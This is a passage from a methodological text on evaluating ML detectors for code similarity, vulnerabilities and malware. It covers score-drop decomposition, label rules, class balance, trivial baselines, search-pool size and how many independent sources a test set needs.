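The most useful control is a reference model trained within the new collection. Suppose a model trained on collection A scores *a* on A and *b* on B. A model of the same type, trained on one part of B and tested on the same examples from B, scores *c*. The drop then has two parts:

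*a* − *b* = (*a* − *c*) + (*c* − *b*)

*a* − *c* measures how much harder B is than A for models tested on the source they trained on, and *c* − *b* measures how much the score on B drops when a model trains on A instead of B. For the graph network in REFuSe-Bench, *c* − *b* was less than 0.01 on the GitHub projects, so unfamiliar data barely affected its score. For jTrans, *c* − *b* was at least 0.21.

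*Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) tested several vulnerability detectors on real-world code, where their F1 scores were on average 73% below the published ones. After retraining on real-world code, the scores were still 54% below, so most of the drop remained when the training data matched the test data. *Beyond Fidelity* (2024) also found that most detectors scored above 90% on a standard collection of test cases and far lower on real-world code, and attributed this to the greater complexity of real programs.

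In other cases the training data matters more. *Evaluating the Out-of-Domain Generalization in Source Code Vulnerability Detection* (Viet, Kim and Quang, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.61 on Devign for a CodeBERT model trained on Juliet, and 0.79 for one trained on Devign. Both models were tested on the same data, so the difference of 0.18 is an estimate of *c* − *b*. The estimate is rough because the precision and recall reported for the second model give an F1 score of 0.82, not 0.79.

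The reference model can exploit shortcuts in B, which raises *c* and makes training on A look worse than it was. If B is small, the reference model may be poorly trained, which lowers *c* and has the opposite effect. A tool that needs no training, such as FCatalog in EXHIB or Ghidra in the tests of FuncRe, avoids both problems, but it shows only whether the examples are harder for that tool.

To measure the effect of label rules, researchers can score the same predictions under several rules. Saul and colleagues did this for REFuSe on the GitHub projects. Under the strictest rule, two functions match only if they come from the same project and have the same full name, including the types of data they handle:

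| Functions count as the same if they share | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Project, name and data types | 0.088 |
| Project and name | 0.130 |
| Name and data types | 0.615 |
| Name | 0.731 |

All four rows use the same model and test functions. The difference of 0.64 is larger than almost any difference between models on that benchmark, so a comparison across datasets with different label rules may measure only the difference in rules. In the malware column of the earlier table, for example, any function from the same malware family counts as a match, which probably helps to explain why the graph network scored 0.59 on malware but only 0.11 on the seven libraries.

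Class balance is easier to control. AUC doesn't depend on it, and for other measures researchers can resample the test set to a fixed ratio. *Graph Is the Verifier* tests its vulnerability detector at ratios from two to 16 harmless functions per vulnerable one. At eight to one, the finished detector had an F1 score of 0.275. A version without the last stage of training scored 0.197, no better than flagging every function as vulnerable, which would score 0.200.

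Comparing scores with those of a trivial rule is a good habit with any dataset. In *VulDec*, Grasso, Liguori and colleagues (2026) report a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the two classes) of 0.61 for detecting flaws in binaries when 3% of the functions are vulnerable. A detector that never flags anything would get 0.49. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) uses a stronger baseline, models trained only on word counts, to find out how much of a published score can be achieved without understanding how the code works.

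A change of task is the easiest of these explanations to overlook. Marcelli and colleagues, who compiled the older Linux set, reported higher scores on it for the graph network than the 0.05 that Saul and colleagues reported in REFuSe-Bench. However, Marcelli and colleagues searched a selected pool, while Saul and colleagues searched the whole set. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of pool size using BinAtlas, enlarging the pool from 10,000 to 100,000 functions with inlining on and everything else the same. HermesSim's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.84 to 0.78, and GMN's fell from 0.49 to 0.34.

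The labels can also record something different from what a search is meant to find. Shi and colleagues inspected 500 functions that matched a vulnerable query in BinAres and found that only 280 were vulnerable. The rest included versions that the manufacturer had already patched. The matches were correct according to the labels, but an analyst looking for flaws would have had to reject almost half of them.

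### How many sources an external set needs

An external test set has the same weakness as any other if its examples come from few sources. Suppose it has *k* independent sources, each with enough examples to measure the accuracy on that source well. If the accuracy varies between sources with a standard deviation of *s*, the 95% margin of error of the average is *t* × *s*/√*k*, where *t* is the same multiplier from the *t* distribution as in the earlier example of ten projects. This gives the number of sources needed:

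| Standard deviation between sources | Sources for a margin of 5 points | Sources for a margin of 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7 | 27 |
| 10 points | 18 | 99 |
| 20 points | 64 | 387 |

The middle row is close to the earlier example, where the classifier is 90% accurate overall, with a correlation of 0.1 within projects. About 20 sources are therefore a reasonable minimum for a rough average, and a set with fewer than ten can detect only large failures.

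The malware detector's AUCs on TRITIUM, INFERNO and SOREL average 97.5%, and with only three sources the formula gives a margin of 6.1 points. Its AUC on the fourth set, ERMDS, was 55%, far below that range. The formula assumes that sources are a random sample from one roughly bell-shaped population, and three similar results can't reveal that a very different kind of source exists.

A developer who worries more about failure on individual sources than about average performance can calculate how many sources to test. If a classifier fails on 10% of all sources, the chance that *k* random sources include none of that 10% is 0.9ᵏ, which first falls below 5% at *k* = 29. The developer therefore needs 29 successes in a row to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the classifier fails on fewer than one source in ten. After three successes, the true failure rate could still be as high as 63% at the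 same confidence level.

The number of sources in a dataset can be misleading when one source supplies most of the data. In the seven-library test of REFuSe-Bench, the encryption library OpenSSL supplies 70% of the functions, so an average over all functions is about as precise as an average over two libraries of equal size. Averaging within each library first, and then across the seven, gives each library equal weight. Saul and colleagues report results for each library separately, so readers can calculate this average.

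What counts as a source depends on what the test set is used to estimate. REFuSe-Bench's main test set contains thousands of GitHub projects, enough to estimate accuracy on another project of that kind. But Microsoft's compiler built all of them, so the whole set counts as one source when estimating accuracy on the output of an unfamiliar compiler.
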